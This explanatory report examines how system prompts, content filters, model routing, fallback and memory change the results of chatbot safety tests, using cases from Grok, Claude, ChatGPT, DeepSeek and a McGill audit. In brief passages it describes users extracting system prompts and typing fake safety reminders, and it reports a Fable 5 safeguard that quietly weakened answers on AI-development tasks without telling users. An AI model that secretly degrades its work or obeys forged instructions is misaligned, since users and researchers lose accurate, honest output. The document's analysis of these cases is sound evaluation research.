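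By late 2026, xAI's repository of Grok prompts was well out of date. The company, whose GitHub account is now named SpaceXAI, last updated the prompts on 18 November 2025, though it updated several of its other repositories in August and September 2026. The repository therefore almost certainly lacks the prompts for newer models such as Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7, and a researcher who used it to reconstruct Grok's recent behaviour would be working with old text.

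### Replaying Grok's old prompts

While the repository was current, it allowed the New York Times to test how xAI's changes had affected Grok's politics. The newspaper published the results in September 2025 in "How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image", which one of its reporters, Kate Conger, discussed on WBUR (2025). The Times took the system prompts that xAI had used on various dates and ran each one through the API with the same 41 political questions, which came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Grok's old answers on X were hard to compare because users had asked different questions at different times.

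When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose "without neutral statistics" under the prompt of 16 May. Under the prompt of 6 July, which encouraged politically incorrect claims, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. When asked how many genders there are, Grok answered "potentially infinite" on 8 July. By 11 July, it dismissed that idea as "subjective fluff" and answered that there were two.

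The overall result was less one-sided than these examples. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the main finding that, by 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about the government or the economy. They had moved to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

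A single average would have hidden much of this. Grok's answers shifted right on more than half of the 41 questions (at least 21) and left on about a third (about 14). If all the shifts were the same size, 21 to the right and 14 to the left would produce the same average as 7 to the right and none to the left. The Times took the leftward shifts as a sign of how hard it may be for Musk to control Grok's behaviour. Those shifts also show that reading a prompt is a poor substitute for testing it, since an instruction to be politically incorrect gave no obvious reason to expect Grok to move left on abortion.

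Like SAFE-Teen, the replay deliberately varied the prompt, so if the model, questions and settings stayed the same, a consistent difference in the answers comes from the prompt. Random variation is less of a concern here than in many comparisons because the Times asked Grok its questions repeatedly, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, and analysed thousands of responses, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

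The Times also tested what it called "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without the instructions xAI uses on X. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant was a deliberate editorial choice. For these questions, the evidence does point more to the prompts than to the model. But "unprompted" may be too strong a word if xAI was already adding the hidden API prefixes that the Future of Life Institute listed that November.

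The experiment is less reliable as a record of what people on X saw, because xAI introduced Grok 4 during the period the prompts cover. If the Times ran all the prompts on one model, it measured their effect on that model, and the Grok that people used in May might have responded differently to the May prompt. If it switched models to match the dates, the change of model could also have affected the answers.

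Search results and other users' posts could also affect Grok's answers. A question sent alone through the API lacks the thread around a post on X and, by default, the web pages that Grok might have read, so the "MechaHitler" search result wouldn't appear in such a test. Grok's answers about political violence may reflect this problem. In June, it told a user on X that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", but with the May prompt it had avoided a similar question in the test. A search, the wording of the user's question or a change to the prompt in between could explain the difference.

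The archive was also incomplete. The Times could replay only the prompts it had, and the public history lacked the sentence that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts. A replay of the published July prompt might therefore have made Grok look safer than it was that week.

The dates of changes to a system prompt matter as much as its text. xAI changed Grok's prompt around 6 July, withdrew it after the antisemitic posts, gave Grok new instructions on 11 July and brought back an earlier prompt on 15 July. As with GPT-4o that April, tests run a few weeks apart could have missed nearly all of these changes.

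### Disclosure by other developers

Few companies have published as much of their system prompts as Anthropic or xAI. The table combines the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison with the later information on those two companies.

| Developer | Published prompts for its chat app | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt for each current model; no tool descriptions | November 2026 |
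| xAI | Prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and some features on X; no updates since November 2025 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | None for its leading models | November 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | None for its leading models | November 2025 |
| Meta | None for its leading models | November 2025 |
| DeepSeek | None for its leading models | November 2025 |
| Z.ai | None for its leading models | November 2025 |
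| Alibaba Cloud | None for its leading models | November 2025 |

Little seems to have changed after the comparison. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. He didn't mention xAI, whose repository had gone five months without an update. A company can also be more open about one product than another. Willison wrote that month about the base instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, but OpenAI had published no equivalent for ChatGPT.

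Models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama models, have no single system prompt, because whoever runs them chooses one. But both companies also offer their own chat services, and the Future of Life Institute found in July 2025 that neither disclosed the prompt it used there. A researcher can therefore download the weights and test the model precisely without knowing what instructions it receives in the developer's own chat service.

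When a company doesn't publish its system prompts, outsiders often rely on prompts that users have gotten the model to repeat. *System Prompts Leaks*, a community collection, includes prompts for GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2, among others. Extracted prompts can be useful, as the GPT-4o launch prompt was in April 2025. But their wording may be inexact, and each comes from one user's session, so it may not match what other users receive. The date a prompt was posted may also differ from the date the company began using it.

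Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must include the system prompt in a Model Report, along with the principles they want the model to follow and the topics on which it should refuse requests (Measure 7.1 of the safety and security chapter). Signing is voluntary. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so a company can meet this requirement without showing its prompt to users or independent researchers. A report containing only the launch prompt would also miss later changes, such as the October rules for Opus 4.7.

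### Arguments for and against publication

xAI defended its openness on the ground that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. The February 2025 incident is good evidence for this view. Users found an instruction that protected the company's owner from criticism, and xAI removed it once they complained. Without access to the prompt, they might have noticed that Grok avoided certain sources but would have had difficulty proving why.

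Publishing system prompts also helps people who aren't trying to find fault with the company. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) calls the prompts an unofficial manual for using Claude and reads them as a list of things the model used to do before Anthropic told it not to. Safety researchers can use that list to write test questions that check whether the model still does those things without the instruction.

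Companies have commercial reasons to keep their system prompts secret, since a good prompt takes work to write and a rival could easily copy it. But users have extracted the prompts of many leading chatbots, so secrecy probably protects less than it seems to. It may hinder careful researchers, who need the exact text and its date, more than competitors, who need only the general idea.

The security argument against publication is stronger. Someone who knows the exact rules can look for wording the rules don't cover. A published prompt may also help people imitate the company. The Opus 4.7 prompt names six reminders that Anthropic may insert into a conversation, for instance when a classifier detects a problem, and a user could type a fake one. In the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions and that it should be wary of any text in a user's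 message that contradicts this. This defence works only as far as Claude follows the instruction. But prompts often leak, so a safeguard that fails once users have read it was already fragile before publication.

When a company publishes only some of its prompt text, readers may mistake it for the whole. A researcher who finds no rule on some subject in Claude's archive may conclude that the app has none, although the rule could be in the version for chats with web search. In July 2025, people who trusted xAI's repository had the wrong text for Grok's worst week. Willison's proposal to publish prompts automatically would fix the delays and omissions caused by manual updates, but only for the prompts a company chooses to include.

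## Filters that block a request or an answer

A system prompt works only if the model follows it, but a filter can stop a request or an answer whatever the model does.

### From a score to a decision

A typical filter scores text in several categories, such as violence or self-harm. The company chooses a threshold for each category, and the product acts on any text that scores above it. OpenAI's moderation service gives scores between 0 and 1. Microsoft's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* warns against reading these as probabilities, so a score of 0.8 for violence doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance that the text is violent. Microsoft's Azure cloud service sorts text into four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) and by default filters anything at medium or above.

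A stricter threshold blocks more dangerous text but also more harmless text, and it is easy to underestimate how much of the blocked text is harmless. Suppose an app receives 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. If the filter blocks nine of those ten and 1 per cent of the rest, it blocks about 100 harmless requests, and more than 90 per cent of its blocks are mistakes.

Complaints about such mistakes give companies a reason to loosen their filters after launch. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the classifiers cautious. They triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions but caught most requests about biology and chemistry. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Someone who asked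 Fable 5 ordinary biology questions in July and again in September would have found it far more helpful the second time, even though the model itself had not changed.

Besides passing a flagged request to another model, the product can show a fixed message or delete an answer already on the screen. It can also let the text through with a label, which helps developers who want to watch for problems before they block anything.

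### Where filters run

Azure customers can set different thresholds for prompts and answers, and some of the filters can label text without blocking it, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. Customers need special approval to switch off the default filter altogether, and Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* links to an application form. Two research teams using ordinary settings could therefore test the same OpenAI model through Azure with quite different filters.

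| Access route | Is a filter on by default? | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's apps, Fable models | Yes | Whether a blocked request goes automatically to another model |
| Anthropic's API, Fable models | Yes | Which model, if any, answers after a block |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Yes, from medium severity | The thresholds; switching the filter off needs approval |
| OpenAI's own API | The moderation service is separate, though other safeguards may apply | Whether to use the service and how to act on its scores |
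| Downloaded weights | No | Everything |

### Telling a block from a refusal

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three cases. A classifier block carries the stop reason "refusal". If the input fails a validation check, the program receives a 400 error. If the model itself declines, the response is ordinary text.

Anthropic's documentation isn't entirely consistent about how to tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal. A billing guide says that the model's own refusals also carry the stop reason "refusal", and that the response's category shows which classifier was responsible. But the developer guide says the category is always empty for refusals that fit no named policy area. A researcher who finds "refusal" with an empty category therefore can't be sure whether a filter or the model declined.

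Cloud services provide similar signals. Amazon's AWS shows the same stop reason, category and explanation for Fable 5. Azure gives every answer a severity level in each of four categories, according to *Class LlmContentFilter*, the documentation for MockServer, a program that imitates such services for testing. These labels let a researcher see that an answer was one level below the threshold, which a count of blocks would miss.

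Automatic fallback can also cause answers to be attributed to the wrong model. The API response names the model that answered, but a script that saves only the text will record an Opus answer as Fable's. If the classifier blocks a streamed answer (one sent piece by piece as the model writes it) partway through, the second model continues from the text already written, so the answer comes from two models. Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic's API may send later messages straight to the second model for about an hour. Those responses don't include a handover marker, because nothing was blocked on that turn. In a test with long conversations, one flagged message near the start could mean that Opus produced most of the results attributed to Fable.

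Chat app users don't see stop reasons, though some apps show a notice of what happened. After a switch to Opus, Claude's apps also label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The model picker then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back.

If there is no notice that a filter acted, the wording of the refusal is a useful clue. A model usually varies the wording of its refusals a little and mentions the subject of the request, while a filter tends to produce one stock sentence. A stock sentence isn't proof of a filter, since a model can also learn one in training. Text that appears and then vanishes is much better evidence, because a model can't remove words that the app has already displayed and other software must have done so.

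Sometimes an outsider can't tell that a safeguard has affected an answer. At its launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard against requests about developing advanced AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, it weakened the answers by design without telling the user, rather than blocking the requests or passing them to Opus. The only disclosure was a paragraph in a 319-page safety document. After protests from AI researchers, Anthropic apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible.

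Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, or three requests in 10,000. A general benchmark of 1,000 questions would probably have missed it. A benchmark of AI engineering tasks could have triggered it repeatedly, and the model would then have appeared to be bad at AI engineering.

A filter can also influence the model's response, as when a classifier prompts Anthropic to insert a reminder into a conversation. If the model then declines in its own words, the result looks the same as an ordinary refusal, although the model might have answered without the reminder.

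When a filter blocks a request before the model answers, researchers can't tell what the model would have written, even if the block is clearly labelled. Suppose a researcher sends 100 dangerous requests. The filter blocks 60, and the model refuses 35 and gives harmful answers to five. Without the filter, the model might have given anywhere from five to 65 harmful answers, so the researcher knows how the product behaved but not how the model would have behaved on its own.

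### A better model in a worse product

In the Alba example the model never changed, but a new version can bring a new model and a different filter at once. If the model gives harmful answers to a share m of test prompts, and the output filter stops a share b of those answers, then

share that users see = m × (1 − b)

Suppose the first version of a model gives harmful answers to 40 per cent of the prompts and the filter stops half of them, so users see harmful answers to 20 per cent. The next version gives harmful answers to 30 per cent, but the filter stops a fifth of these, so users see 24 per cent. The product has become less safe even though the model has improved. The filter would need to stop at least a third of the new model's harmful answers to keep the product as safe as before.

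| | First version | Next version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful answers from the model | 40 | 30 |
| Harmful answers that the filter stops | 20 | 6 |
| Harmful answers that users see | 20 | 24 |

An unchanged filter could produce these numbers, though the more obvious explanation is that the company loosened it. Suppose the filter catches blatant harmful answers and misses subtle ones. Of the first model's 40 harmful answers, 20 are blatant and get blocked, so the other 20 get through. The second model has learned to avoid most blatant harm, so the filter catches only six of its 30 harmful answers and 24 get through.

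A filter's success rate therefore depends partly on the model it is used with. A company that tested its filter on the old model's answers can't assume the same rate for the new one. A researcher also can't estimate the new product's safety by multiplying the new model's result by the old filter's success rate, which here would give 15 per cent instead of 24.

### Filters against real incidents

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested filters on real chatbot failures, whereas companies usually test them on text written for the purpose. They reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 for which a substantial part of the conversation was public. In one, Microsoft's chatbot Tay claimed that the Holocaust "was made up". The researchers also wrote a harmless version of each conversation by correcting the chatbot's replies and leaving the user's messages unchanged. They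 then ran both sets through ten moderation systems and three general-purpose language models instructed to act as moderators.

| System | Harmful conversations flagged, of 68 | Harmless versions flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| LangChain Eval | 47 | 8 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
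| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o as moderator | 61 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as moderator | 60 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as moderator | 51 | 2 |

OpenAI's service caught 8 of the 68 incidents and Azure's caught 33. LLM Guard caught 52, but it also flagged 35 of the harmless versions, about half. (Le Jeune and colleagues list its false positive rate as 40 per cent, but that figure is the share of its flags that were wrong.)

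The low counts don't necessarily mean that the filters failed to catch what they were designed to catch. More than a third of the incidents involved false or invented information, and a filter with no source of facts can't detect a plausible falsehood. Other incidents mainly harmed the company, such as a chatbot making unauthorised promises to customers, which a filter for hate and violence isn't designed to flag. The general-purpose models had an advantage because the researchers gave them RealHarm's own list of hazards and the whole conversation.

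The choice of incidents also makes filters look less effective than they are. A conversation that a filter stops rarely becomes news, so most public incidents are cases that got past whatever protection the chatbot had.

One scoring rule favours filters that can't follow a conversation, including Azure's and OpenAI's. For these filters, the researchers counted an incident as caught if any message in it triggered the filter, even one from the user, but in the harmless versions they checked only the chatbot's messages. A filter that reacted to the user's wording could therefore be credited with a catch without risking a false alarm for the same words. Azure's result of 33 catches and one false alarm may look better than it would in use.

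Le Jeune and colleagues caution against treating such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark, and the systems date from early 2025 or before. But the differences are large enough to matter when comparing products. A model behind OpenAI's moderation service would have had very different protection against these 68 failures than the same model behind Azure's filter.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

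The latest Fable and Mythos, released on 9 November 2026, are again one model with different filters. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, which lacks those safeguards according to Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026).

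The previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have identical weights, but Mythos relaxes certain safeguards for approved customers, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models. The name "Mythos" therefore doesn't quite refer to the bare model. Access for the life sciences came first and access for cybersecurity was to follow, so a customer approved for one might still have faced the filters for the other. The same document describes the Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic evaluated as having no safeguards, so the tested version may have had fewer layers than the one customers received.

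Two products with the same weights are useful to researchers because a difference between them on the same test should come from the safeguards. When Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests on Fable 5 with fallback turned off, the classifiers kept it from making any progress. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks and had the most robust safeguards of any model it tested. Meanwhile, Anthropic was offering the same model to approved defenders as Mythos 5 for its strong hacking skills.

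Readers of such documents need to check which configuration each result describes. In Anthropic's standard tests of harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single-message requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. When Anthropic tested the model in its own chat app, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the results. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, and it began letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Users who moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 therefore got a new model and a new filter at the same time.

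Fallback to another model can make a comparison between Fable versions almost meaningless. In June 2026, Claude's apps sent blocked cybersecurity requests from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's help page, they also send such requests from Fable 5.2 to Opus 4.8. A researcher who put hacking questions to both versions in the app could be comparing Opus 4.8 with itself and report that nothing had changed. The researcher might find an improvement on biology questions, but it could come from Opus 5, which has replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for that subject.

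### DeepSeek's app, API and weights

Filters can be checked for more directly when a model's weights are downloadable. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and offered the same model through its own app and API. The best-known differences between these three ways of using R1 concern political censorship more than safety, but the filtering works the same way.

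When users asked about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, DeepSeek's app sometimes began to show R1's answer, then replaced it with a stock sentence suggesting another topic. Developers who used DeepSeek's API reported getting an error with the message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. When people ran the downloaded weights, there was no company filter to delete text or return an error.

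Even without the app's filter, R1 declined many of these questions or repeated the Chinese government's position, which must have come from training. To correct this, Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a retrained version called R1 1776 in February 2025 that would answer them. A researcher who tested only the app would have attributed some of the filter's deletions to the model. Finding fewer refusals from the weights could also have led a researcher to wrongly attribute all of the app's refusals to the filter.

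### Limits on Grok's image editing

Two consumer products with the same name can also have different restrictions. Around the start of 2026, people on X were using Grok to turn photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases children, into sexualised images. On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate and edit images with Grok in replies. The separate Grok app still offered the same functions for free.

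On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers. Journalists who tried the separate Grok app over the following days could still make such images.

The first limit restricted who could use the function, so it can't have made the image model any safer. The second could have involved retraining, but the results continued in the separate app, which suggests that X had added a restriction to one product. A researcher who tested Grok on X in early January and again at the end of the month could have recorded a large improvement, while one who used the Grok app might have found little or none.

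## Which model answers, and with what tools and memory

When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable, a less capable Claude model usually answers it. ChatGPT also switches between models, often for reasons unrelated to danger, such as the user's subscription or how many messages they have sent.

### Subscription, usage and difficulty

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT to its GPT-6 models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, plans such as Plus and Pro get GPT-6 Sol, while the free and Go plans get GPT-6 Luna. In the previous generation, Luna was the fastest and cheapest model. Two researchers who test "ChatGPT" on the same afternoon are therefore testing different models if one has a free account and the other has a Plus account. In August, free users gained a "Think" button for harder questions, which makes Luna reason for longer but doesn't switch to a stronger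 model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*.

Heavy use can also change which model answers. In July 2026, ChatGPT users who reached their limit for GPT-5.5 Instant got GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which didn't appear in the app's list of models. A researcher who pasted in several hundred questions could have crossed the limit partway through and recorded the remaining answers under the wrong model's name. OpenAI removed the limit on free users' text chats in August, but some paid models still have one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, someone on the $200 Pro plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro moves to GPT-5.6, from the previous generation.

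Difficulty most affected the choice of model when GPT-5 launched in August 2025. ChatGPT then combined a fast model with a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI ended this switching for Plus and Pro users on 14 September 2026, and they now choose the amount of reasoning themselves. ChatGPT Business still has a setting for automatic switching.

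The amount of reasoning behind each setting can change too. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster answers, and accidentally shortened it for Extended as well. It restored Extended on 4 February. App tests of Extended between those dates ran with less thinking time. This could affect a safety result, since Muse Spark failed less often in SAFE-Teen at a higher reasoning setting.

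### Conversations about distress

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router for emotional conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that when a conversation touched on sensitive topics, the app might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 meant to handle them with extra care (Willison, 2025). The router decided this separately for each message. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked, but The Decoder reported that it otherwise gave no notice. Users had also spotted a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety" answering some messages.

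Within weeks, OpenAI changed where the router sent these messages. On 3 October, it updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, and announced that it now handled signs of acute distress as well as the reasoning model did. The router then began sending messages with such signs to GPT-5 Instant, which answers sooner. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), this happened whenever the user had selected automatic mode or a model without reasoning. One such model was GPT-4o, which stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. A researcher who selected GPT-4o in the app in autumn 2025 and described a suicidal crisis could therefore have received an answer from GPT-5.

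OpenAI ended automatic switching for hard questions in September 2026 but kept switching "for safety purposes". Its announcement doesn't say what triggers a switch or which model takes over. By then, quick replies and longer reasoning no longer always came from separate models. GPT-5.6 Sol had given paying users both since August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). A safety switch could now mean a different model, more reasoning by the same one, or both.

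Claude's safety switching now extends beyond Fable. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 passes some biology questions to Opus 5 and some hacking questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic is also refining the classifiers to consider "account trust signals", so the same question from two accounts could go to different models.

### Why an API call can't reproduce the router

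Naming a model in an API request bypasses the router, but the name "GPT-5" was itself misleading. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* explains that it meant a system of reasoning models, non-reasoning models and a router in ChatGPT, but only the reasoning model in the API. Setting reasoning to the minimum didn't produce the app's fast model, which was a separate model that developers could call as gpt-5-chat-latest.

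A researcher could therefore test both models but still not know how often ChatGPT used each one. If the router sends a share wₖ of distress messages to model k, and that model answers a share mₖ of them badly, then

share of bad answers = Σₖ wₖ × mₖ

Suppose the fast model answers 20 per cent of these messages badly and the reasoning model 5 per cent. If the router sends half of the messages to each, users get bad answers 12.5 per cent of the time. If the router later gets better at detecting distress and sends 80 per cent to the reasoning model, the figure falls to 8 per cent. API tests of the two models would still give 20 and 5 per cent.

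Researchers could write their own router, but they would have to guess how OpenAI's router decided on any given day, because OpenAI kept training it on users' behaviour. They may also lack access to some of the models. For example, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini as a fallback for ChatGPT without changing the API.

### GPT-5's update of 3 October 2025

GPT-5 Instant kept its name when OpenAI updated it, so the name in the app worked like an alias. OpenAI reported that the update led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour in mental-health conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compares the versions and distinguishes them by date. The table shows the percentage of answers that an automatic grader judged free of disallowed content.

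| Subject of the test | Version of 15 August | Version of 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 27.3 | 92.6 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7 | 97.6 |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 |
| Exploitative sexual content | 78.5 | 91.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 90.6 | 95.9 |
| Non-violent illicit activity | 72.0 | 80.0 |
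| Violent illicit activity | 78.2 | 83.4 |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3 | 70.6 |
| Non-violent hate | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Threatening hate | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| Personal data | 87.6 | 90.8 |
| Extremism | 93.3 | 92.5 |

The gains on mental health and emotional reliance are very large for an update that didn't change the model's name. They probably overstate the difference in ordinary use, because OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A model that was no better overall might still have scored higher than the August version on these cases because it failed on different ones.

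The headline range of 65 to 80 per cent doesn't follow from the table. Failures fell by 90 per cent on mental health and 95 per cent on emotional reliance, but by only 47 per cent on self-harm intent. OpenAI presumably based the range on other measurements.

For ChatGPT users in acute distress, the improvement may have been even smaller. The table compares two versions of GPT-5 Instant, but in late September the router was already sending some of these conversations to a reasoning model that OpenAI considered about equal to the new Instant. A person in crisis might therefore have received an equally good answer a week before the update.

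Researchers could not keep using the August version of the fast model through the API. The blogger Durner noted that gpt-5-chat-latest, unlike OpenAI's other API models, had no dated versions. Despite its name, gpt-5-chat-latest now points to an old model, the snapshot "previously used in ChatGPT", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat*.

Sometimes a model changes for only a few days while its name stays the same. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The company had wanted to improve the length of answers, but its monitoring detected more content flags.

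### The McGill audit

An audit by Steel and colleagues shows how the choice of model can complicate a comparison between an app and an API. In May and June 2026, they ran 420 tests on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, half in English and half in French. The tests covered six of the seven kinds of harm in Canada's Bill C-34: intimate images made without consent, bullying of children, self-harm by children, hatred, violence and terrorism. The researchers left out the seventh, child sexual abuse material, for legal reasons.

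Each test was a conversation of up to 20 exchanges in which an AI model played a determined user. A test counted as producing harmful output only if a second AI model judged an answer both convincing and specific. This happened in 145 tests, or 35 per cent. Each row of the table covers 60 tests.

| Product | Access route | Model that answered | English | French | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | API | GPT-5.3-chat | 67% | 57% | 62% |
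| ChatGPT | App | GPT-5.3-mini (93%), GPT-5.5 (7%) | 33% | 43% | 38% |
| Gemini | API | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 47% | 62% |
| Gemini | App | Gemini 3.5 Flash (60%), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (40%) | 70% | 63% | 67% |
| Claude | API | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Claude | App | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| Meta AI | App | Not identified | 10% | 0% | 5% |

ChatGPT's app produced harmful output much less often than its API, but Steel and colleagues couldn't tell why. The app mostly used GPT-5.3-mini, a smaller model than the one they had tested through the API. It sometimes started a conversation with the stronger GPT-5.5 and switched to the smaller model partway through. The app may also have had extra protections, though the researchers saw no blocks. A smaller model could also look safer because it gave vague or clumsy answers, which would not count as harmful output.

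The Claude comparison is the cleanest because Haiku 4.5 answered through both the app and the API. The API produced harmful output once in 60 tests and the app four times, a difference that chance could easily explain. Gemini's app and API also had similar results, but the app used a lighter model part of the time. If that model was safer or more dangerous than Gemini 3.5 Flash, it could have hidden an effect of the app's other layers.

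Meta AI's rate was low, but its app blocked 87 per cent of the conversations, often at a harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. The audit didn't count refusals of legitimate requests, so its scores don't reflect this serious drawback.

The researchers' policy memo describes a "fortyfold gap between products". That figure appears to compare 40 harmful results from Gemini's app with one from Claude's API, so the two differ in access route as well as company. The differences between apps alone are still very large, with Gemini's rate about 10 times Claude's and 13 times Meta AI's.

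Results also varied by type of harm. ChatGPT helped with intimate images in all six tests on each route, so its app's lower overall rate comes from other subjects. On self-harm, Claude's app offered a crisis line or similar resource in 11 of 12 tests, ChatGPT's in six and Gemini's in five. Meta AI blocked ten of its 12 self-harm conversations. In three tests across the products, a model offered a crisis resource but also produced harmful output.

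Steel and colleagues tested each combination of product, access route, language and harmful objective up to three times, and the verdicts disagreed in 27 per cent of the combinations. The share was 50 per cent for Gemini and 35 per cent for ChatGPT. Some of the disagreement comes from the simulated user, which wrote new messages each time.

The audit also includes a small comparison between model versions. When Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through the audit, the researchers ran the same API tests on it that they had run on its predecessor, Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

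| Harmful output through Gemini's API | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 58% | 62% |
| English | 57% | 77% |
| French | 60% | 47% |
| Self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Bullying of children | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Terrorism, in English | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Intimate images | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The overall rate barely changed, but the new model did much better on self-harm and much worse on bullying. Testing either subject alone would have shown a clear but misleading difference in safety between the versions. The counts are small, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain. The comparison is still better controlled than the one between ChatGPT's app and API, because the researchers kept the test procedure and access route the same.

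The researchers sent their API requests through a broker, OpenRouter, whose choice of host could also have affected the answers. They used OpenRouter because many independent apps do.

### Search, memory, settings and age

Text that the app adds to a message can also change the answer. ChatGPT has web search on by default, and the pages it finds can change from day to day, so if a tester repeats a question a month later, the model may be given different pages.

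ChatGPT's memory draws on saved facts and earlier conversations, but users see only part of what it used, according to Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization*. If someone tells ChatGPT in March that they are recovering from an eating disorder and asks for a strict diet plan in May, a model with memory may recognise the danger. An API request containing only the May question would leave out the earlier disclosure, so the model would have no reason to recognise it.

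Memory can also make a product more dangerous. Steel and colleagues warn that an app that remembers a vulnerable teenager for weeks could deepen the teenager's dependence and tailor harmful content to them. Their tests started with new accounts that had no history, so they didn't measure this danger or the possible benefit of memory. The researchers then reused each account for many tests, so memory could have carried over between them, although they found no answer that mentioned an earlier conversation.

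OpenAI has since updated ChatGPT to recognise signs of harmful intent that emerge gradually, both within one conversation and across several. In its tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. A test made of isolated messages would not detect this protection.

Account settings can also change the answers. Paying ChatGPT users can save up to 5,000 characters of custom instructions, which can affect the style and behaviour of every answer. Users in the United States can connect their medical records, and ChatGPT may then use those records when they ask about a symptom. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has accounted better for the user's local time.

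Researchers can exclude memory, custom instructions and plugins from a ChatGPT test by using temporary chats, which ignore all three by default. In August 2026, OpenAI added an option to start a temporary chat with personalisation on. Researchers can therefore compare responses with and without personalisation in one account, though they still can't see the whole input.

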